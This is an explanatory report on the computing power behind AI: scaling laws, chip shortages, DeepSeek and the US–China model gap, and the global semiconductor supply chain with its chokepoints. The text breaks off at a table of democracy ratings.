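During this first stage of training, called pre-training, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. In 2022 a team at Google's DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict which word a writer will choose next. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β were both around 0.3. Since computation is proportional to N × D, ten times as much computation is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as many tokens. That lowers the avoidable part of the loss by roughly 30%.

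Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. They gave companies some confidence that a larger run would produce a better model, but they also imply diminishing returns, since each further 30% reduction in the loss takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Researchers also cannot tell from the loss which new tasks a model will be able to do.

Since 2024, developers have put much more computation into post-training, which follows pre-training. In reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the successful approaches. The model may need many long attempts at each problem, and generating them takes chips, just as answering users does. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis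 estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. The formula of six operations per parameter per token therefore covers a shrinking share of what these companies do with their chips.

Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length before answering. Each token a model produces takes about two operations per parameter, or 800 billion operations for the 400-billion-parameter example. A 500-token answer takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 40 times as high.

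Progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024. After the first reasoning models appeared that September, the top score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The timing fits the idea that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the acceleration, but it doesn't show how much of it came from better data and larger clusters.

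### Running models for many users

Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes two. Inference has therefore used as much computation as pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, which is 60 trillion tokens for the example model.

Large companies reach such totals quickly. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's models were handling more than 15 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software, according to Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026), a Japanese analysis of Chinese AI. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens take less than three days. Handling that traffic with the example model would require about 500,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, 25 times as many as in the training example. The true number is probably lower, because smaller models handle many requests and servers can reuse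 work on text they have already processed. Still, a company with enough chips to train a model may have far too few to offer it to the public.

AI agents add to the demand. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and reading the results, so a single task can use many more tokens than a conversation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future if they run on cheap models.

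### Spending, growth and the shortage of chips

Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown. Computation made up nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017, according to CSET.

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and demand has grown even faster. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes in its May 2026 paper *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* that chips have replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing capacity. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI.

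Chipmakers couldn't respond quickly because a new fab takes two to four years to build. They had also invested cautiously because, after the pandemic, they had expanded to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, and then lost money. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. In April 2026 he didn't expect supply to catch up before 2027.

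Executives who are raising money or selling chips have reasons to talk up demand, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against exports to China. Rental prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. Computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, yet CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. AI companies were also rationing computing power. Anthropic, for example, tightened usage limits for its Claude models at busy times.

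The shortage varies by region. By late November 2026, parts of Asia had spare capacity because the new US rule on remote access had cut off Chinese customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Can better algorithms replace chips?

The scaling laws describe what a given method achieves with more computation, but researchers have found many better methods that achieve the same result with less. Hoffmann's team showed that a model with 70 billion parameters could outperform one with 280 billion, using about the same training computation, because it learned from far more text. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued for two years, the example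 run would shrink from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and finishing it in 70 days would take 2,500 H100s instead of 20,000.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese developers have worked especially hard on efficiency, "largely out of necessity" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He describes three of their main methods. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of the arithmetic for each token. Sparse attention lets a model consult only selected parts of a long text, whereas a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Quantisation rounds the weights, which reduces both arithmetic and memory use.

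But these methods are also available to companies with more chips. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, a developer with 100,000 chips can still use it to train a better model than a developer with 10,000 can. American laboratories use quantisation too, and Chinese ones publish many of their techniques. CNAS points out that efficiency gains haven't reduced total demand for chips, because companies have used the savings to build larger models and serve more people.

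Researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, since they have to test ideas by training models. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that the chip shortage makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers in the United States, who would have less freedom to experiment there. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Pay also matters, and Qian estimates that salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those in the United States.

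Better algorithms therefore reduce the number of chips needed for a particular result, but having more chips is still an advantage. The best-known test of this came when a Chinese company succeeded with a fairly small cluster.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. By the company's measurements, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's weights for anyone to download. Investors had assumed that only companies with very large stocks of the latest chips could compete at this level, and US technology shares fell sharply.

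DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to sell in China under the US export rules of October 2022. For AI work, it calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the main training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the figure that newspapers around the world repeated. The chip-hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

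6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Each chip had to perform about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak, for the run to finish in the reported time. The run took about a fifteenth as much computation as the 400-billion-parameter example.

The $5.6 million was neither what DeepSeek paid nor the cost of developing the model, as Mynavi News notes. It left out earlier research and trial runs, salaries, data and the further training that produced R1. It also priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. At the H100's launch price, buying 2,048 chips would cost about $70 million, not including servers, networking and a building.

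DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Executives at Alibaba and Tencent have also called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint, according to Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was urging the US Senate to tighten the controls. Chan, who is more doubtful about the controls' long-term effect, also says Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, partly because they have less money.

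DeepSeek's trouble with its next model showed how much it had depended on Nvidia. Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, but it failed to train the model on them and had to delay the release, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported. DeepSeek previewed V4, the generation after that model, in April 2026 and has since been adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

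### The gap between Chinese and American models

Every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI.

Government tests in 2026 gave similar results. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Anyone can download open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with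 six to ten for most of 2025.

Other reports describe the gap between American and Chinese AI as almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on LiveBench, a test made up of questions and puzzles (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

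Two models can get similar scores on a test and still differ greatly in ability, especially when the test has become too easy. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has never published the PortBench tasks, so developers couldn't have trained on them. CAISI is part of the US government, so it isn't neutral, but it reproduced Z.ai's own results on two public tests.

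The strongest challenge to the importance of chips since DeepSeek came in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Days earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Kimi K3 ranked third on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said a talented team and strong research had made up for much of the shortage, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

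By September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it had also done less well on difficult security tasks, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

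In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of the difference comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is older than Fable 5.2, and reports that the gap could grow to nine months. These figures compare released models, so they don't include any lead a company has in models it is still testing.

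### Being first, catching up and serving the public

The lag of several months suggests that chips matter more for reaching a capability first than for reaching it later. The first developer has to run experiments that fail and has no working model to copy, while a later developer benefits from published research and more efficient methods. If the computation needed to reach a capability halves every eight months, a developer seven months behind needs about 55% of what the leader used.

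Better algorithms alone would not let a developer with very few chips follow so closely. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it would have to wait about 27 months on the same trend. To keep up, Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and use distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also thought the results were too good for distillation alone to explain.

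The November 2026 rule on remote access will test how much Chinese developers depend on American chips. Moonshot trains on rented computing power, mostly overseas. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's next flagship was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the rule could delay it further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, they will strengthen the case that better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

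Serving a model to the public is harder with few chips, because each additional user takes up chip time. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued after Kimi K3's release that a small laboratory can reduce the computing power needed to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one." Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

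A company with too few chips to serve its customers can publish its model's weights, so that other companies can run the model on their own chips. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks a shortage of chips for serving customers partly explains why Chinese companies release their models openly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Export controls can limit how many customers a Chinese company serves from its own data centres, but they don't stop an American company from downloading the same model and running it on Nvidia chips in the United States.

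## Who designs and makes AI chips

A developer who can't buy enough AI chips can't easily have its own made, because almost all leading designs depend on the same few companies. Nvidia's Rubin, which entered full production in mid-2026, is typical. Each package holds two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory, and 72 packages fill one server rack. Nvidia (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for these systems, and 150 of its partners are in Taiwan.

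### Design and design software

Nvidia is based in California and owns no fab. Its engineers work from a process design kit, a set of files in which the foundry specifies the transistors, wiring and layout rules of one node. They license some standard circuit blocks, design the rest and simulate the whole chip before production, because a mistake found later can delay the chip by months. A layout for TSMC's 3 nm node won't work at Samsung, so changing foundries means redoing much of the design.

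By the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI. Google came second, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares. Huawei's share of the chips was about 6% in 2025. All of these companies except Huawei are American.

A rich company can start designing chips fairly quickly. Grunewald and Phenicie note that Google spent 15 months on its first TPU, then released the next three generations at intervals of 27, 15 and 15 months. Persuading other companies' programmers to use a new chip takes much longer.

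Nearly all chip designers depend on design software from three companies. Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, an Oregon-based unit of the German company Siemens, together had about three-quarters of the market in 2024. Their programs place billions of transistors and predict how heat and wiring delays will affect them. The three companies work with foundries for years before a new node opens to customers, so that their tools match its design rules. A newcomer can sell a program for one task, but building a full set for the newest node would probably take a decade or more.

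### Chipmaking equipment

TSMC needs EUV lithography to print Rubin's finest patterns. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of tin droplets every second and turns them into plasma, which emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Mirrors project the mask's pattern onto the wafer because glass lenses would absorb the light.

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and its own subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, after years of research, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in mass production until about 2019. A newcomer could learn from ASML's work, but would still have to find or develop suppliers for parts that only one company now makes.

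Most layers of a chip don't need EUV, so fabs print them with deep-ultraviolet machines, mainly from ASML and Japan's Nikon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of the machines that deposit, etch, coat and inspect the layers. In 2020, Khan and Flynn estimated that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held over 90% of the world equipment market, and China about 2%. Chinese toolmakers have grown since then, so the 2% figure is out of date.

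### Fabrication

TSMC makes Rubin's processor dies in Taiwan on its 3 nm node. Its total 3 nm output was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and TrendForce reported a projection of about 180,000 for the end of 2026. Google's TPUs and many smartphone chips compete for the same production lines.

CNAS estimates that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, but this is only an approximation, since almost the same figure was in use in 2023. Revenue figures are more current but cover old nodes as well as new ones. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share in 2022 was 54%.

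A new company needs longer than the two to four years an established chipmaker takes to build a fab. Rapidus, a Japanese firm founded in 2022, planned to begin mass production in 2027, even though it had licensed 2 nm technology from IBM, received more than a trillion yen in state support and had full access to ASML's machines.

### High-bandwidth memory

Each of Rubin's eight memory stacks contains 12 dies, for a total of 96 per package. The manufacturer thins the dies, stacks them and joins them through thousands of vertical connections. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing, about 11% of the finished stacks will be bad (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

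SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Industry estimates gave SK hynix 60% to 70% of the HBM supply for Rubin's launch, Samsung 25% to 30% and Micron the rest, according to The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory*. But an analyst at Counterpoint Research expects Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

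HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that Samsung had 38% of all DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%. CXMT, founded in 2016, took ten years to reach that share, mostly with ordinary memory rather than HBM.

The memory makers also depend partly on TSMC. Each stack of HBM4, the current generation, sits on a base die that controls the memory above it. Samsung makes its own base dies, but SK hynix orders them from TSMC.

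### Packaging, materials and server assembly

TSMC joins the processor dies and memory on an interposer, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). CNAS says nearly every major AI chip uses it. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). That would be a 19-fold increase in five years. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor and Intel in the United States also offer advanced packaging. Packaging plants cost less than fabs and need less precise machines, so an experienced company can add capacity in two or three years.

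Many specialised materials come from Japan. Shin-Etsu and Sumco make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Japanese companies supply around nine-tenths of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) for EUV. The food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film in the substrates under high-end processors. A competitor might copy the chemistry within a few years, but chipmakers are slow to switch because a new material can disrupt hundreds of later steps. In October 2026 Nvidia committed billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the extra capacity should arrive in 2027 and 2028.

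Server assembly is the easiest step to enter. Taiwan's Foxconn competes with Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro, China's Lenovo and many others to build Rubin systems. Foxconn puts its share of the AI server market at about 40%. The racks need liquid cooling and very high power, but an electronics manufacturer can equip a plant for them in a year or two.

The table sets out the steps by country. The times in the last column are rough estimates for a well-funded newcomer that can buy equipment and parts freely. They draw on cases such as Google's TPU, Rapidus and CXMT.

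| Step | Leading firms and their home countries | Latest share | Main production sites | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: over 66% of computing capacity in use (end of 2025) | US, China | 1–3 years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US unit of a German firm) | About 75% together (2024) | Mainly US | 10 years or more |
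| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the US | 15–20 years |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US, Japan and Netherlands: over 90%, including lithography (2020) | US, Japan, Southeast Asia | 5–15 years, depending on the tool |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC: about 90% | Taiwan, with less in South Korea and the US | 5 years or more |
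| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | SK hynix: 60–70% of Rubin's supply (mid-2026) | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | About 10 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor, Intel (US) | TSMC: nearly every major AI chip | Taiwan | 2–4 years |
| Specialised materials | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Ajinomoto (Japan) | Japan: about half of wafers, 90% of EUV photoresist | Japan | 3–10 years |
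| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Foxconn: about 40%, by its own estimate | Taiwan, Mexico, US | 1–2 years |

### Headquarters, factories and suppliers

A chip company may not make its chips in its home country. Micron, an American company, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and Taiwan's TSMC is expanding in Arizona. A factory may also depend on suppliers in a third country.

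TSMC has its headquarters in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and 87% of its employees work on the island. It lists eleven fabs in Taiwan and five elsewhere: two in China, two in the United States and one in Japan. Over 90% of its capacity is in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). The fabs in China and Japan make older kinds of chip, as will one under construction in Germany.

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. Industrial Info, a market research company, estimates the fab's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. That is 120,000 to 360,000 a year, or about 1% to 2% of TSMC's 2025 capacity of more than 17 million wafers. This share understates Arizona's importance because the total includes many wafers of older chips. Arizona's output is equivalent to 8% to 25% of TSMC's 3 nm output at the end of 2025.

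Apple expects the Arizona fab to make over 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If the chips average 100 square millimetres, they would require about 13,000 wafers a month, which is consistent with Industrial Info's estimate. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the groundbreaking that the company had shipped millions of server processors from Arizona, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

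The fab can't make Rubin, which needs the 3 nm node. TSMC plans to start 3 nm production at its second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027 and 2 nm production at the third by the end of the decade. On December 4, 2026, it broke ground on the fifth but gave no production date. The whole plan, which grew from $165 billion to $265 billion in July 2026, includes ten fabs and two advanced packaging plants.

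Even with these plants, most of TSMC's production will stay in Taiwan. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below once the plants there were complete, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. In October 2026, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

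Arizona's lack of local suppliers is a bigger weakness than its factories. In Taiwan, TSMC can get almost anything it needs within an hour, and Hsinchu Science Park alone has 189 semiconductor companies. Patel and his co-authors found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not yet set up in Arizona, so its fab there still relied largely on materials and engineers from Asia. In 2025, an outage at a local gas supplier sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million that quarter, though the outage may not have been the only cause.

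The United States also has too little packaging capacity. TSMC only began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, so AI processors made in Phoenix have had to go to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. If they could no longer make that trip, the United States would have processor dies but no quick way to turn most of them into working AI chips.

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, predicted in 2022 that American chipmaking would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". He had reason to be sceptical, since an earlier TSMC fab in Washington state earned profit margins 20% to 25% lower than the company's Taiwanese fabs on identical products. So far TSMC's Arizona fab has done better than he expected. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was contributing to profits by July 2026. But it has sold its chips during a severe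 shortage, so its results don't show how it would compete in a weaker market.

### Why so few firms remain

For each node, Khan and Flynn counted the companies that, in 2019, could make or planned to make chips at that node or a more advanced one. The table gives some of their figures by headquarters location.

| Node and first year of mass production | Total | US | Taiwan | South Korea | China | Japan | Other |
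|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm (1999) | 94 | 24 | 9 | 4 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| 90 nm (2003) | 48 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| 45 nm (2007) | 26 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 nm (2014) | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 nm (2016) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 nm (2020) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three companies Khan and Flynn counted at 5 nm were TSMC, Samsung and Intel, although Intel's capacity was only planned. The same three are at the leading edge now. TSMC and Samsung produce chips at 2 nm, and Intel has a comparable node, 18A. Rapidus would be the fourth company to reach this level. SMIC has reached 7 nm without EUV, which raises Khan and Flynn's count at that node from three to four.

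The three leaders differ greatly in size. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 wafers a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026, while Intel's main 18A fab will reach about 40,000 when fully equipped. Intel also has few outside customers. Its foundry division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, but only $307 million came from other companies, mostly for packaging.

Rising costs drove many companies out. A leading fab cost more than $10 billion in 2020, and equipment made up as much as 80% of that. Two years later, TSMC (2022) expected to spend about $40 billion on its first two Arizona fabs, which would together make over 600,000 wafers a year. Spread over five years, the investment comes to

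$40 billion ÷ (5 × 600,000 wafers) ≈ $13,300 per wafer,

before wages, electricity and materials. If the fabs ran half empty, the figure would be $26,700. A company therefore needs enough orders to fill a fab before it can compete on price, and customers are reluctant to place large orders with a fab that has no record.

TSMC's size lets it keep investing more than smaller foundries can. It spent $13.84 billion on plant and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is more than four times SMIC's total sales in the previous quarter.

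Experience matters because a fab's early wafers contain many defects. Yield is the share of dies that work. In a simple model, where defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An AI processor die of 8 cm² has a yield of 45% when D is 0.1, but only 20% when D is 0.2. A wafer holds about 65 such dies, so the better fab gets 29 good ones and the other gets 13. For a phone chip of 1 cm², the yields are 90% and 82%. Designers can rescue some faulty processors by switching off the damaged parts, but a new fab is still at a much greater disadvantage with large AI chips than with small phone chips.

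The same formula helps put Arizona's early results in context. In 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona said its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that Arizona was mostly making dies of about 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia dies of close to 800. TSMC had also been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had already solved many of the problems.

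Engineers find the causes of defects by studying large numbers of wafers, so the foundry with the most orders learns fastest. Its suppliers learn with it, as toolmakers adjust their machines to its manufacturing processes and design software companies test their programs on them. A competitor with equal funds would still have to build these relationships, and its customers would have to redesign their chips for a less proven factory.

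The memory industry consolidated for a somewhat different reason. Companies often invested when prices were high and finished their fabs after prices had fallen. According to CNAS, repeated slumps bankrupted producers, and the number of significant companies fell from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

### What the chain needs from China

China plays a small part in making the most advanced chips but a large part in supplying raw materials. The US Geological Survey estimated that China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2024. China also refines roughly 60% of the world's germanium and mines about four-fifths of its tungsten. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%.

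Gallium compounds go into power converters and the lasers that send data through optical cables. Chipmakers add germanium to some silicon transistors to make them faster, and use tungsten for tiny electrical contacts. The motors that position wafers inside chipmaking equipment contain rare-earth magnets, and fabs polish wafers with cerium oxide, a rare-earth compound.

The high percentages partly reflect low Chinese prices rather than scarce deposits. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and producers elsewhere closed plants because Chinese gallium was cheaper. World output in 2024 was less than 1,000 tonnes, so a few new plants could replace much of China's supply within several years. Replacing China's rare earths would take longer, because separating them requires chemical expertise and large plants that few other countries have. TSMC has begun asking equipment makers about machines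 with fewer rare-earth parts in case China restricts exports, but Observer describes the talks as preliminary.

Data centres also depend on finished Chinese components. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers of optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light so that data can travel between servers. American and Japanese companies make them too, but replacing the Chinese supply quickly would be hard while demand is so high.

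### Chokepoints, shortages and new capacity

A shortage isn't the same as a chokepoint, where a refused buyer has nowhere else to go even when goods are plentiful.

EUV lithography is the clearest chokepoint, since ASML is the only seller and developing a replacement could take well over a decade. Leading-edge fabrication is another, since only three companies have the technology and all depend on ASML. HBM has also had only three suppliers. CXMT could become a fourth, although its growth so far has come mainly from ordinary memory. After its stock market listing, it planned a second factory in Beijing that would bring its capacity to around 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

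Design software is a weaker chokepoint than chipmaking equipment. A buyer that is cut off can't get a full set of tools for the newest nodes elsewhere, but it can keep using old versions or illegal copies. An EUV machine needs spare parts and regular visits from ASML's engineers. CSET therefore recommended controlling equipment and materials such as photoresist first, and limiting chip-design software only as a backup.

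Chip design and server assembly each have a few leading suppliers rather than one. Nvidia's share is very large, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all make working alternatives, and dozens of companies can build servers. Advanced packaging is closer to these than to EUV because, although TSMC dominates it, several other companies have the skills and are adding plants. For other equipment and for materials, the number of suppliers varies by product. A fab may have a choice of etching machines but only one source of a particular coating.

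Most of the new capacity will ease shortages without removing chokepoints, because the companies building it are already dominant. TSMC plans to increase its 2 nm capacity by 70% a year through 2028. The main new memory fabs won't open until 2028, according to a Counterpoint analyst. The packaging shortage is easing sooner. Packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chips in 2023, but by spring 2026 CNAS considered wafers and memory more serious constraints.

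New entrants could reduce the dependence on TSMC. Besides Rapidus, Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a fab called Terafab. They aim to produce a test chip in mid-2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk has acknowledged that the schedule is very uncertain. Both projects would give Nvidia and other designers more choice. But Rapidus is in Japan and Terafab would be in the United States, so neither would help a buyer that both governments had blocked.

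## Whether the supply chain is held by democracies, and why that is said to matter

Advocates of export controls often call the countries at the supply chain's chokepoints "the democracies". The label fits the countries that design AI chips and make their most difficult parts, but fits the places that assemble servers and host data centres much less well. One of the main arguments for keeping the supply chain narrow doesn't depend on the countries being democracies.

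### How democracy indexes rate the suppliers

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy has such elections but falls short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or fair voting. An electoral democracy meets those standards, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive.

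Freedom House, a research organisation in Washington, scores political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) divides countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. The table gives V-Dem's ratings for 2025 and the other two organisations' for 2024.

| Place | Role in the supply of AI computing | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
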